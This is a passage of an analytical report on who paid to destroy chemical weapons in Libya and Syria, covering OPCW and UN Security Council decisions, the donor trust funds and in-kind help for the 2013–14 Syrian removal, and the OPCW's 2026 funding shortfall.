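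The estimate is crude, because a line can be drawn through any two points and the two projects were very different. Shchuch'ye needed about 100 buildings, as well as machines to drill open shells, so its fixed cost was certainly far above $42 million. Its cost for each extra ton must have been lower than $183,000. Even so, the comparison suggests that Albania's cost per ton was high mostly because it had so little to destroy, and that the high cost is not in itself evidence of waste.

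States with small stockpiles can avoid much of the fixed cost of destruction by using equipment that already exists. A donor can move a portable unit from one country to the next, or the state can ship its chemicals to a plant abroad, and Libya eventually used both methods.

### The cost of Libya's delay

The State Department played down Libya's withdrawal, but the Mail & Guardian's *US-Libya chemical arms-related deal in doubt* (2007) reported that some American officials feared losing a critical opportunity to destroy the weapons. Libya had promised to do the work itself. The OPCW (2008) recorded that Libya destroyed nothing in 2007 and was still struggling to choose a technology and build a plant. It had earlier destroyed 551 metric tons, or 39 per cent, of its less dangerous category of weapons, but none of the mustard, which it had to destroy by the end of 2010.

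Libya finally began destroying its mustard agent in late 2010 and had destroyed about half when work stopped in February 2011, as the uprising against Gaddafi became a war. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* reports that neither side used chemical weapons and that American intelligence sources said the stockpiles remained secure.

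Work under the contract would probably have finished before the war. Albania's project took two and a half years from assessment to final demolition. A Libyan project that began in December 2006 and took as long would have ended in mid-2009. This estimate is far from certain, since the Libyan site was harder to work in and Shchuch'ye opened almost three years late under American management. But the project could have run 20 months late and still finished before the fighting started.

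Libya had enough oil income in 2007 to pay for the destruction itself, but American help could still have been useful. Outsiders stood to gain from having the weapons destroyed sooner, while Gaddafi had no reason to plan for his own overthrow. Nobody is known to have stolen the mustard, but donors could not have counted on that in 2007. Destroying the 24 tons quickly might have been worth $45 million to them.

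After the war, Libya's new government told the OPCW about mustard-filled shells and bombs that Gaddafi had left out of his declaration. A contract to destroy the declared stockpile would have left these weapons in place.

Foreign governments helped Libya finish the work after the war. Canada gave C$6 million in 2012 to help Libya resume destruction sooner, according to the OPCW's *Canada Contributes CAD 10 Million to Syria Trust Fund* (2014), and Germany also contributed. Libya finished destroying the bulk mustard in 2013. An American team with a portable oven then destroyed the last filled shells and bombs by early 2014, according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2018).

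Libya still had its precursors. StrategyPage reported that the country had the facilities and trained staff to destroy them, but that disorder there had prevented it. In late 2014 Libya asked for foreign help to ship about 850 tons of them abroad, as other states had just done with Syria's chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* put the amount removed in 2016 at more than 500 metric tons, and named two chemicals, phosphorus trichloride and 2-chloroethanol. Paul Walker, a member of the association's board, warned that terrorists could have stolen the chemicals, and thought they would more likely have used them directly as poisons than made them into nerve agent or mustard.

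The convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, so the removal needed approval from the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council. Both approved it in July 2016. A Danish ship took the chemicals out of Libya, and a German state-owned company destroyed them at Munster, where it already had a plant for old munitions. It finished in November 2017. The White House thanked nine countries for helping to disarm Libya, including Denmark, Germany, Canada, Britain and Italy.

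By then Libya's ability to pay mattered much less than it had in 2007. A government that did not control its own territory could not safely guard the chemicals or run a plant, however much oil it sold. Libya needed a ship and an escort to remove the chemicals, and a working plant in another country to destroy them.

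## 2013–2014: Removing Syria's declared arsenal

On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a district of Damascus. Syria was in the third year of a civil war and had never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used against civilians, including children, "on a relatively large scale". The Syrian government denied responsibility but agreed to give up its arsenal after the United States threatened military action.

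Russia and the United States negotiated the terms over four days in Geneva and announced them on 14 September. Syria joined the convention the same day and promised to apply it immediately, a month before it formally took effect there. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014. Syria said it could not pay for the work, so about 30 governments gave money, and several also lent ships, a port or incinerators.

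### The decisions of 27 September

The OPCW Executive Council's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set the timetable on 27 September 2013. Syria had 30 days to submit its full declaration and until 1 November to destroy its equipment for making and filling chemical weapons. It had to eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. Russia and the United States had been given ten years to destroy their chemical weapons and later received extensions.

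The Council also gave inspectors an immediate right to enter any site in Syria. They had to visit any place that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the OPCW's director-general considered the visit unwarranted or consultation had settled the matter. In other countries, a government that suspected an undeclared site had to ask for a challenge inspection.

A few hours later the UN Security Council endorsed the timetable in Resolution 2118. The resolution authorised other governments to transport, transfer and destroy Syria's weapons, something the convention would otherwise have forbidden. It encouraged them to provide money, equipment and staff, but did not require anyone to pay.

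Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. The OPCW had seen the American-Russian plan only 13 days before the Council's decision, but it had been preparing for some role in Syria since 2012 and had about 60 volunteers ready to go.

In its declaration of 23 October, Syria asked for the chemicals to be destroyed abroad, since it did not think it could meet the deadline at home. The chemicals were easier to move than Russia's weapons had been, because the Council's list covered mustard agent, ingredients for nerve agents and empty munitions, but no filled shells. Sarin, for example, can be made by mixing a chemical called DF with isopropanol, a common alcohol. Syria would destroy its own isopropanol, and foreign ships would carry away the DF.

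### What the Council decided about the bill

The Council approved the detailed terms on 15 November, its own deadline. Under the convention, a possessor state must pay to destroy its chemical weapons, and the Council has no power to waive that obligation. The OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) worked around the obligation without changing the rule.

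In paragraph 6 the Council recorded that Syria had told members it was "unable to meet the costs of destruction" outside its territory. The Council did not endorse this claim or cancel Syria's obligation. It asked the director-general to open a trust fund and invited members to contribute. Paragraph 7 required him to report back if the money looked likely to fall short. No government had agreed to cover a shortfall, so if donors had refused, the Council would have had to find another solution.

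Under paragraphs 4 and 5, Syria would own the weapons until they were destroyed, wherever that happened, but would no longer have possession, jurisdiction or control once they left the country. A state's duties under the convention cover weapons it owns as well as weapons it holds, so Syria arguably kept the duty to pay.

In paragraph 12, the Council ruled that governments helping with transport or destruction would not take on the obligations of a possessor state. These governments still had to admit inspectors, protect people and the environment, and let Syrian representatives observe the work. Without the ruling, a government that carried Syrian mustard agent on its ship might have had to declare the agent, destroy it and pay for the inspections.

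Syria interpreted the decision in its own favour. In the *Syrian Arab Republic Statement Delivered by Mr Husamuddin Alla*, made at the same meeting, its assistant foreign minister welcomed what he called confirmation that Syria would bear no responsibility for the weapons once they had left, and said it would have no financial obligations for destruction abroad. Neither point is in the text. The Council had ended Syria's control of the weapons, which is narrower than its responsibility for them, and had not mentioned its financial obligations. In a later statement to the Council, published by the OPCW, the European Union insisted that Syria was still responsible for getting its weapons removed and destroyed on time.

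Alla also said that Syria could not pay for verification and inspection because of the economy, foreign sanctions and the need to put citizens' basic needs first. The Council had the power to waive the verification cost, but its November decision contained no waiver.

In October 2013, the OPCW told members that their dues should pay for verification in Syria in 2014, subject to any decisions about reimbursement by Syria. Early in 2014, the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders wrote in *Getting by with a little help from my friends*, a post on his blog The Trench, that he still expected the OPCW to recover these costs from Syria.

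In practice, other members paid. The OPCW later said that its regular budget and two trust funds had covered verification in 2013 and 2014, and that the money left in the trust funds was covering it in 2015. It mentioned no payment from Syria.

Syria also tried to reduce its costs at home. It asked to convert 12 production facilities to peaceful use, arguing that destroying them would burden its economy and could damage groundwater, while conversion would create jobs. The Council eventually ordered the destruction of 12 facilities (seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures), and by December 2015 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 11. The November decision had asked donors to pay only for destruction abroad, but a new fund that the OPCW opened two years later could also pay for destroying the remaining facilities inside Syria.

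### Three funds

Donors could give to three funds. The UN fund paid for logistics, including trucks, cranes, generators, port fees and training for Syrian officials. The OPCW's inspection fund, opened in October 2013, covered inspectors, their equipment and oversight of the removal. The OPCW's destruction fund, created under the November decision, paid commercial companies to destroy chemicals outside Syria.

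The table compares the balances at the end of January with those at the end of July, using two lists from the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014).

| Fund | 31 January 2014 | 31 July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| UN fund | $7.0 million received, $9.0 million pledged | $8.0 million received |
| OPCW inspection fund | €6.6 million received, €2.1 million pledged | €6.5 million received |
| OPCW destruction fund | €14.5 million received, €27.9 million pledged | €50.3 million received, €0.6 million pledged |

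The July list gives a subtotal of €48.3 million received for the destruction fund, but the individual contributions add up to €50.3 million, the same as the final total in the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2015).

Most of the money came within five months of the November decision. The European Union promised €12 million in December 2013 and signed the contract in February 2014. On 25 February Japan gave €13.25 million, the largest donation to the destruction fund at that point, according to the OPCW (2014). That brought the two OPCW funds to about €57.3 million in payments and pledges, by Zanders's count, or more than two-thirds of the organisation's annual regular budget.

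Donors also moved money as the needs became clearer. Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and others shifted about €7 million from the inspection fund to the destruction fund, more than remained in the inspection fund. Japan had planned to give the UN fund $9 million but gave it only $1 million, and almost doubled its donation to the OPCW.

Donors paid nearly all of what they had pledged. By the end of July, every government that had a pledge to the destruction fund outstanding in January had paid it in full, apart from small differences probably due to exchange rates. The European Union still owed €600,000 of its €12 million. The members of the Global Partnership, by contrast, had spent only 41 per cent of their pledges after five years. The sums for Syria were much smaller, and a donor could transfer the money in a single payment without first negotiating access, taxes and liability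 with the possessor.

Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's director-general, said in an interview reproduced in Arms Control Law's *Üzümcü* (2014) that finance was never a problem. That was true of destroying the chemicals, which the OPCW had expected to cost €25 million to €30 million, but smaller costs were harder to cover. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp 2015), a review written for the OPCW, found that the organisation's general fund had to pay for work that neither trust fund covered. The many different conditions donors attached to their money also made extra work for a small organisation.

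Syria also took up inspectors' time, accounting for 42 per cent of the days they spent on chemical weapons in 2014, according to the OPCW (2015). Trapp reported that the mission delayed or displaced some of the OPCW's routine work. The trust funds paid for some temporary replacements, but experienced inspectors were not always available to hire.

### Ships, a port and incinerators

The operation also depended on help that does not appear in the three funds' accounts. Syria brought the chemicals to its port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian cargo ships took them out, escorted by warships from several countries, including Russia, China and Britain. Finland supplied a chemical emergency team on the Danish ships.

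A Danish ship carried the most dangerous chemicals, mustard agent and DF, to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, where crews transferred them to an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, on 2 July 2014. American specialists on board neutralised them at sea by hydrolysis, the water-based process described earlier. A German state-owned company then treated the liquid waste from the mustard agent.

Britain sponsored the destruction of other ingredients at two commercial plants on its territory. The OPCW hired companies for most of the rest. It invited bids on 20 December 2013, the day the European Union announced its €12 million, and chose Ekokem in Finland and a Veolia plant in Port Arthur, Texas. According to Trapp, the tender was worth about twice the OPCW's normal annual spending on purchases, so the OPCW brought in two outside consultants to help assess the bids.

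The table shows the main contributors' cash and other help, as the Joint Mission listed them in July 2014, with a few additions from Trapp.

| Contributor | Cash to the two OPCW funds | Cash to the UN fund | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €13.6 million | None | Armoured vehicles, satellite images |
| Japan | €13.3 million | $1.0 million | None listed |
| Canada | €8.0 million | None | Flights; a separate C$5 million for the *Cape Ray* operation |
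| Germany | €5.0 million | None | Treatment of about 370 tonnes of liquid waste, naval escort |
| Italy | €3.0 million | None | Port, armoured ambulances, naval escort |
| Britain | €2.3 million | None | Destruction of about 200 tonnes of ingredients, naval escort, armoured vehicles |
| Norway | €2.2 million | None | Cargo ship, naval escort |
| United States | €1.5 million | $2.0 million | The *Cape Ray* and its equipment, trucks, packaging, armoured vehicles |
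| Netherlands | €1.5 million | $2.1 million | Flights |
| Finland | €0.7 million | None | Emergency response team |
| Denmark | €0.3 million | $0.6 million | Cargo ship, naval escort, flights |
| Russia | None | $2.0 million | Naval escort; trucks, tents and water tanks for Syria |
| China | None | None | Naval escort; ambulances and cameras for Syria |

Cash alone is therefore a poor measure of who contributed most. The United States gave the destruction fund nothing, but it provided the ship and equipment used to destroy the most dangerous chemicals. Denmark gave less than €1 million in cash, but the operation relied on its cargo ship.

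Nobody published a total value for the in-kind help. The Joint Mission's lists gave a value for only one item, Canada's C$5 million (almost $4.7 million) for the *Cape Ray*. Zanders thought that cash and in-kind help together might exceed the OPCW's annual regular budget, but he did not estimate the value of the ships.

The three funds received a total of about €63 million, or roughly $85 million. For about 1,000 metric tons of chemicals, that is around $85,000 a ton, less than half the American cost per ton at Shchuch'ye and about 3 per cent of the cost per ton in Albania. Including the ships and the American equipment would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. But Syria's chemicals were probably still much cheaper to destroy than Albania's, because commercial companies could burn many of them in existing plants.

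The weakness of relying on lent ships was that Syria controlled the schedule. Syria was supposed to remove the most dangerous chemicals by 31 December 2013 and nearly all the others by 5 February 2014. It missed both dates, and then the 27 April deadline it had set for itself. The European Union told the Council of its "deep concern" at the delays. The last shipment left almost six months after the first deadline.

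The governments that lent ships paid for this delay. A cash gift to a trust fund has a fixed cost, but a government that lends a ship has to keep paying the crew until the cargo arrives. The war was an obstacle, and Syria had warned in November that the timetable depended on security and on getting the equipment it needed. But Syria was not paying for the ships, so it had no financial reason to hurry.

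The OPCW reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of 98 per cent of Syria's declared chemical weapons by 30 September 2014, when the Joint Mission closed. By December 2015 the figure was 99.6 per cent, and the last hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive chemical, was being destroyed in Texas.

### Syria's frozen money

European Union sanctions had frozen assets belonging to Syria's central bank and state-owned companies. On 10 February 2014 the EU tried to make some of that money available for the chemical weapons work. Catherine Ashton, its foreign policy chief, said the frozen assets "could be invested into the OPCW fund", according to Republika's *Syria says 'hypocrisy and evasion' on EU intention* (2014).

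The next day a source at the Syrian foreign ministry called the plan "a flagrant violation of international law". The source also accused the EU of trying to avoid its own commitment to fund the work, according to Al Arabiya's *Syria slams EU plan to use frozen funds for disarmament* (2014).

*Council Regulation (EU) No 124/2014* (2014) exempted from the asset freeze "payments by Syrian State-owned entities or the Central Bank of Syria" made to the OPCW, on Syria's behalf, for verification or for destroying the weapons. The EU had not taken the money, and a Syrian institution still had to make the payment. The regulation did not compel the central bank to pay, so Syria could block the plan by doing nothing.

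Confiscating the money instead would have been much harder for the EU to defend. Governments generally treat a foreign central bank's assets as protected from seizure, and other countries with reserves in Europe would have noticed that theirs could be seized too.

There is no sign that any of the money reached the funds. The Joint Mission's July 2014 list includes no payment by Syria or from frozen assets. The destruction fund's final total in December 2015 was €50.3 million, the same amount the named donors had given by July 2014, so any other payment into it could only have been very small. A direct payment to the OPCW for inspections would not appear in those figures, but the OPCW's later account of how it funded verification does not include one either.

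Syria's objection to using its frozen assets also suggests that it was at least partly unwilling to pay. Alla had named sanctions as one reason Syria could not pay, and the exemption removed that obstacle for money held in the EU. Syria could not spend those assets on anything else during the freeze without another exemption, so it would have given up little at the time by using them.

Syria had other reasons to refuse. It would have wanted the assets back after the war, and it regarded the sanctions as illegitimate, so agreeing to a payment might have looked like accepting the sanctions. If the frozen assets were small, Syria could have been both unwilling to spend them and unable to pay the whole bill.

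The European Union signed over its own €12 million the following Monday, according to EUbusiness' *EU offers EUR 12m to destroy Syria chemical arms*. Waiting until Syria used the frozen money would have put more pressure on Damascus, but it would also have risked delaying the work.

### Who did not give

Zanders compared the donors with the members of two groups that regularly call for disarmament, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Arab League. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, had 120 members, among them Syria. Only India had promised money, €736,000. No member of the Arab League had contributed, and no country in Africa, Central America or South America had either, though tiny Andorra had given €15,000.

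Zanders was especially critical of Syria's neighbours. He argued that they could contribute greatly to the regional disarmament they called for by helping to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and that the money would not go to President Bashar al-Assad, whom some of them opposed. He also singled out Iran, which chaired the Non-Aligned Movement and had suffered chemical attacks in its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

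His count holds up for cash, since Bulgaria was the only new cash donor on the Joint Mission's list by July. But it understates other kinds of help. Lebanon, an Arab League member, let goods and staff cross its territory and use its ports and airports. Belarus, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, sent field kitchens.

The missing donors made little difference to the outcome. If each of the other 119 members of the movement had matched Andorra's €15,000, they would have added about €1.8 million, or 3 per cent of the cash. A few Gulf states could have paid far more, but once Japan, the EU and Canada had covered more than 60 per cent of the destruction fund, the others had little reason to contribute.

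### Did paying reward Syria?

The obvious objection is that foreign governments paid to remove the weapons of a regime that many of them believed had just gassed its own people. Syria also received trucks and ambulances, while a government that had kept no chemical weapons received no such help.

As with American aid to Russia, how much Syria gained from the foreign funding depends on what it would have done without it. Syria would probably have kept the weapons. It had held them for years, probably as a deterrent, and gave them up only under the threat of an American attack. If it would have kept them, the funding freed no Syrian money for the war and helped remove something Syria valued.

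The order of events also suggests that the money did not persuade Syria to disarm. Syria joined the convention on 14 September, a month before the first OPCW fund was ready for donations and two months before the Council asked for a destruction fund. In the terms used earlier, P was probably negative for Syria until the United States threatened to attack. Afterwards Syria was willing to hand the weapons over as long as others paid, and foreign funding met that condition.

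The equipment is a more reasonable worry, because trucks that carry chemicals to a port can later carry soldiers. Russia, Belarus and China gave some supplies directly to the Syrian government. Western governments mostly sent vehicles through the United Nations, which gave them somewhat more control. The sums were small next to the cost of a civil war, but Syria's list of requests was long enough to cause a dispute. Alla complained in November that somebody had leaked the list to the press.

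The main reply to the objection is that without foreign money, about 1,000 tons of chemicals would have stayed in a country where the government was losing and regaining territory. Rebels or terrorists could have captured them, or the government could have used them again. In December 2015, fighting still kept inspectors from reaching the last of the 12 production facilities, an empty hangar, and nobody could have removed chemicals from a place like that.

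Insisting that Syria pay first would probably have caused a long delay. Members had once argued for more than a year about how to charge for inspectors' salaries, and Libya's dispute with the United States left its mustard agent in place until a war began. Bombing the stockpile could have released the chemicals or left them unguarded.

One weakness of the reply is its assumption that the removal took away Syria's ability to use chemical weapons. The operation covered only what Syria had declared, and investigators later concluded that the government had kept some weapons back. Donors may therefore have paid to remove only part of the arsenal. Removing 1,000 tons of chemicals from a war zone was still a large gain, and withholding the money would not have revealed the hidden weapons.

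A government that already has chemical weapons might wait for an offer like the one Syria received instead of paying for destruction itself. Nobody would build the weapons just to get such an offer, because the builder would spend money on them and then lose them. The Council seems to have had the risk that governments would wait in mind when it stated, in both its September and November decisions, that they created no precedent. Other states therefore could not claim the same treatment as a right, but they could still ask, as Libya did in late 2014.

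## 2014–2026: Syria's undeclared weapons and a shortage of money

The money that governments gave in 2013 and 2014 paid for destroying the chemicals Syria had declared. It could not ensure that Syria declared everything, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons until at least 2018. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look for what he had hidden. Foreign donors paid for most of that search, but in November 2026 the OPCW was about to stop sending people to Syria because its members, chiefly the United States, had not paid their regular dues.

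### Attacks after the chemicals left

Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, while Syria was still delivering its declared chemicals to the port of Latakia. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but a state does not have to declare chlorine it holds for ordinary industrial uses such as purifying water. Shipping the declared stockpile abroad could not stop these attacks, because the government could easily get more chlorine.

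Syria had supposedly given up the ingredients for sarin, but on 4 April 2017 an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had also attacked nearby Ltamenah with chemical weapons on 24, 25 and 30 March. In April 2018 chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, outside Damascus, and the investigators again blamed the air force. Syria and Russia rejected these findings.

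The removal may still have saved lives. None of the later attacks killed nearly as many people as the 2013 Ghouta attack, and the government had about 1,000 fewer tons of chemicals to use. But the United States bombed Syrian targets after both Khan Shaykhun and Douma, so fear of more strikes may partly explain the lower death tolls.

### What Syria left out

The OPCW started questioning Syria's declaration in 2014. According to its monthly report of April 2026, its staff had raised 26 issues since then and resolved seven. The OPCW said the other 19 involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified. At that rate, resolving the rest would take more than 30 years.

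More money would have done little to speed this up while Assad was in power, because only the government could give the inspectors what they needed: documents, access to sites, and scientists who could speak freely.

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and settle every open question about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote, until the director-general reported that it had taken all three steps.

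Assad's government never did, and the suspension was still in force when the government fell. Assad evidently preferred losing Syria's vote in The Hague to admitting to weapons that investigators had linked to attacks on civilians.

### Paying for the investigators

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, established whether someone had used toxic chemicals in a given incident, but it had no mandate to say who. The joint UN-OPCW team could name a culprit, but Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and the OPCW created the Investigation and Identification Team. The vote was unusual because in the treaty's first 15 years members rarely took substantive decisions except by consensus (Caves and Carus, 2022, *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*).

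The regular budget and voluntary contributions paid for this work. The regular budget covered permanent staff and, from 2019, part of the new team's work. Members adopted the 2019 budget by 99 votes to 27. The voluntary contributions came mainly through the Trust Fund for Syria Missions, which the OPCW opened in 2015. That fund also supported the work on Syria's declaration and, later, the search for Assad's hidden weapons.

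By April 2026, 32 countries and the European Union had given or pledged €64.3 million to the Syria Missions fund. That is more than the €50.3 million donors gave to destroy Syria's chemicals abroad, but it was spread over ten years rather than one. The OPCW's monthly report gives one total for the whole fund, so it does not show what either investigating team cost.

A government that voted against the attribution team still had to help pay for it through its dues, but it could choose not to give to the trust fund. The 2026 donor list includes Chile, although no South American country had given money for the 2013–14 operation. It still includes no Arab state, and neither Russia nor China.

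### Inspectors go back

Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, visited Damascus on 8 February 2025, two months after Assad fell, and the new government promised full cooperation. OPCW teams started deploying in March. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

By April 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. They thought at least four of the locations might be ones Syria should have declared. At that pace, visiting the rest would take about five more years. The Syrian authorities had also handed over 37 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages, and staff had to register and analyse each document.

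In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to the Aleppo area, where Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation. In March the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria because of threats linked to unrest in the region, and postponed interviews and visits.

In May inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Assad's government had hidden, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security*, an article by the chemical and biological weapons expert Gregory Koblentz, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire. Syria started destroying the munitions in August. It destroyed 42 that month, with OPCW verification, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

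In 2013–14, donors paid to remove most of what Syria admitted to having. These finds show that some of what it concealed was still usable as a weapon or dangerous to handle 12 years later. But 42 munitions are few compared with 1,000 tons of chemicals, and nobody yet knows how much more there is.

### Destroying weapons where they are found

Under the convention's ordinary procedure, a state declares a chemical weapon, stores it under seal, and agrees a destruction plan that goes to the Executive Council. This procedure does not suit an old shell that inspectors find in a damaged building in Syria, where there may be nobody able to guard the building or move the shell safely.

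FDD (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that Arias had asked the Council in July 2025 for money and for legal authority to destroy such finds on the spot. The Council agreed to a procedure in October, in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Syria, after consulting the OPCW's staff, decides that it cannot store or handle the weapons securely and that someone can destroy them safely on site.
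2. Syria declares the weapons, and the OPCW verifies the declaration.
3. The two agree on a destruction plan and a verification plan. The Council does not have to approve these in advance but must hear of them promptly.
4. The destruction goes ahead under OPCW verification.

The convention's limits on destruction methods still apply, and the two sides have to preserve evidence of past attacks. The Council said, as it had in 2013, that its decision set no precedent.

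The procedure should save money on guards, storage and transport, but it still requires inspectors. If they cannot travel, Syria cannot properly destroy what it finds, no matter who pays for the explosives experts and equipment.

### Unable this time, more than unwilling

Under the convention, the new government inherited Assad's duty to destroy the weapons. In its October decision, the Council recognised that Syria would need help, and listed the reasons. The old programme was secret, its records were incomplete, and few people who understood it remained. The country was short of money and equipment after 14 years of war. Terrorist groups and remnants of the old regime threatened the work, and air strikes had hit suspected sites.

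The decision "calls upon" states that can afford it to provide money, training and equipment if Syria asks, but, as in 2013, no state is required to do so.

The case that Syria could not pay is much stronger in 2025 than it was under Assad, who rejected even the use of his own frozen assets. The new government gave inspectors "unfettered access" to sites and people, according to the Council, and issued visas quickly. The most it would spend of its own money (P, as defined earlier) was probably above zero but far below the cost. Its cooperation has not been perfect. In November 2025 the OPCW sent members a list of Syria's needs, covering safe access to sites, expertise, training and minimum conditions for deployment, and by the following April it was still waiting for Syria's written comments.

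The conditions for restoring Syria's rights suited the old government, which knew where the weapons were and would not say, but the new government could not declare everything because it did not know everything. In November 2025 the members let the Council restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made", instead of requiring all three steps. In late April 2026 the OPCW still recorded that Syria had completed none of them. The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, a report for the Syrian state news agency, said that the decision was by consensus.

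Members gave up some leverage by restoring Syria's vote early, but they probably lost little. Syria was already opening its sites, and members could not pressure its government into sharing information it did not have.

### What the OPCW asked for and what it got

The OPCW sent members an estimate of the cost of the Syrian work on 29 April 2025 and a call for voluntary contributions on 5 June. By April 2026 it expected to have €15.8 million from donors for Syria that year, including pledges not yet paid. This was about 94 per cent of the 2026 cost, leaving €1 million to raise. It still needed a further €12.5 million for 2027.

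| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Given or pledged to the Syria Missions fund, 2015 to April 2026 | €64.3 million |
| Available for work in Syria in 2026 | €15.8 million |
| Further money needed for 2026 | €1 million |
| Further money needed for 2027 | €12.5 million |
| British gifts to the fund since Assad fell | £3.85 million |
| British money for destruction led by Syria | £7 million |
| German and Spanish gifts, November 2026 | €1.75 million |
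| Dues that members had not paid to the OPCW's regular budget in 2026 | About €20 million |

Denmark, which had lent a cargo ship in 2014, was among the fund's donors. Britain described its £3.85 million as the largest contribution by any state party since Assad's fall. The money came in instalments, including €585,000 in September 2026 (Ali, 2026, *UK provides €585,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*) and a further £350,000 that Britain announced at the members' annual conference in November.

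Britain gave almost twice as much for destruction led by Syria as it gave to the OPCW's fund. The OPCW's money pays for inspectors to look, take samples and check, while Syria needs vehicles, protective suits and trained people to secure and destroy what the inspectors find. Koblentz (2026) noted in February, in *Assad loyalists are regrouping*, that governments had so far given most of their help to the OPCW. He wanted them to help the Syrian government directly, because Assad's supporters were rearming and might get hold of the missing weapons.

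Both kinds of aid depend on the OPCW to verify the result. Member states pay for verification mostly through their dues, and the dues were the part of the funding that fell short.

### How the money ran out

The OPCW's regular budget for 2026 was about €83 million, or €6.9 million a month. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the conference in The Hague on 23 November that members had failed to pay roughly €20 million of that, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*.

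The United States owed the most. Its dues for the year were €17 million, about 21 per cent of the total, and by October it had paid only 20 per cent of them, according to Koblentz, quoted by Reuters in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If the United States paid nothing more before the conference, it owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the shortfall, and other members owed the remaining €6.4 million or so.

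Organisations like the OPCW expect some members to pay late, so they keep a reserve. For decades the United States has paid many of its international dues late in the year, from a budget that starts in October. A low figure in early October therefore did not prove there was a crisis, but an empty account in late November was much more serious.

Dallafior said that the OPCW's €8 million reserve was gone. If the OPCW had spent evenly through the year, the dues it received and the reserve would together have lasted until early November. It was still working in late November, so it had presumably already put off some spending.

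Dallafior had warned diplomats in early October that the OPCW might have to curtail "core activities", including deployments to Syria. On 20 November she told staff by email that operational work would pause in December so that the organisation could assess its situation and revise its plans for 2027.

TASS gave 1 December as the start of the pause, but Russia's Lenta.ru, in *Организации по запрещению химического оружия стало не хватать денег на работу* (2026), and Egypt's El Balad, in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*, gave 1 January as the date of a possible suspension. Both dates could be right if the December pause was for planning and a longer one would follow in January unless new money arrived.

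A pause saves only part of the OPCW's spending, because it has to keep paying its staff and rent whether or not inspectors travel. If, for example, these fixed costs take €5 million of the €6.9 million it spends each month, halting everything else would save €1.9 million a month, and it would take more than six months to make up the €12 million that the reserve did not cover. Sputnik's *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026) quoted Dallafior as saying that operations would have to stop so that the organisation could meet its financial obligations, which put salaries and contracts ahead of inspections.

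During the funding shortage of 2001 and 2002, the convention at least protected inspections at working destruction plants. By 2026 those plants had closed, and inspections in Syria had no such protection.

### Why gifts for Syria could not keep the Syrian missions going

The Syrian missions stopped even though donors had paid for nearly all of that year's work. Dallafior wrote in the email that the pause would include "activities partly funded through voluntary contributions", and named deployments to Syria among them. The word "partly" suggests that the missions also depended on other money.

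Some costs of a trip to Syria are easy for a donor to identify, such as flights, armoured vehicles, local security and laboratory tests. The trip also depends on people and services that the OPCW maintains all year. The OPCW must employ and train inspectors, and staff in The Hague plan the visit, buy the equipment, assess the risks and read the documents that come back. The regular budget pays for much of this. If that money runs out, a full trust fund can still pay for the flights, but the OPCW may not have the staff and support to carry out the trip.

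Donors' terms prevent the OPCW from using their money to cover shortfalls elsewhere. In November 2026 Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but El Balad reported that both gifts were for specific trust funds, such as those for Syria and for training, and could not cover the operating budget gap.

If the OPCW kept 7 per cent of the German and Spanish gifts for administration, as it did with the 2013 funds, it would have about €120,000, or 1 per cent of the €12 million gap. It would need about €170 million in new gifts to close the gap through this 7 per cent charge alone.

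Donors can change the purpose of a gift, as several did in 2014. They could also have given money for general expenses, but they would then have been paying another member's dues, and a legislature that had approved money to destroy Syrian nerve gas might not approve money for American arrears. Earmarks are also useful because they let a donor tell its taxpayers what their money bought.

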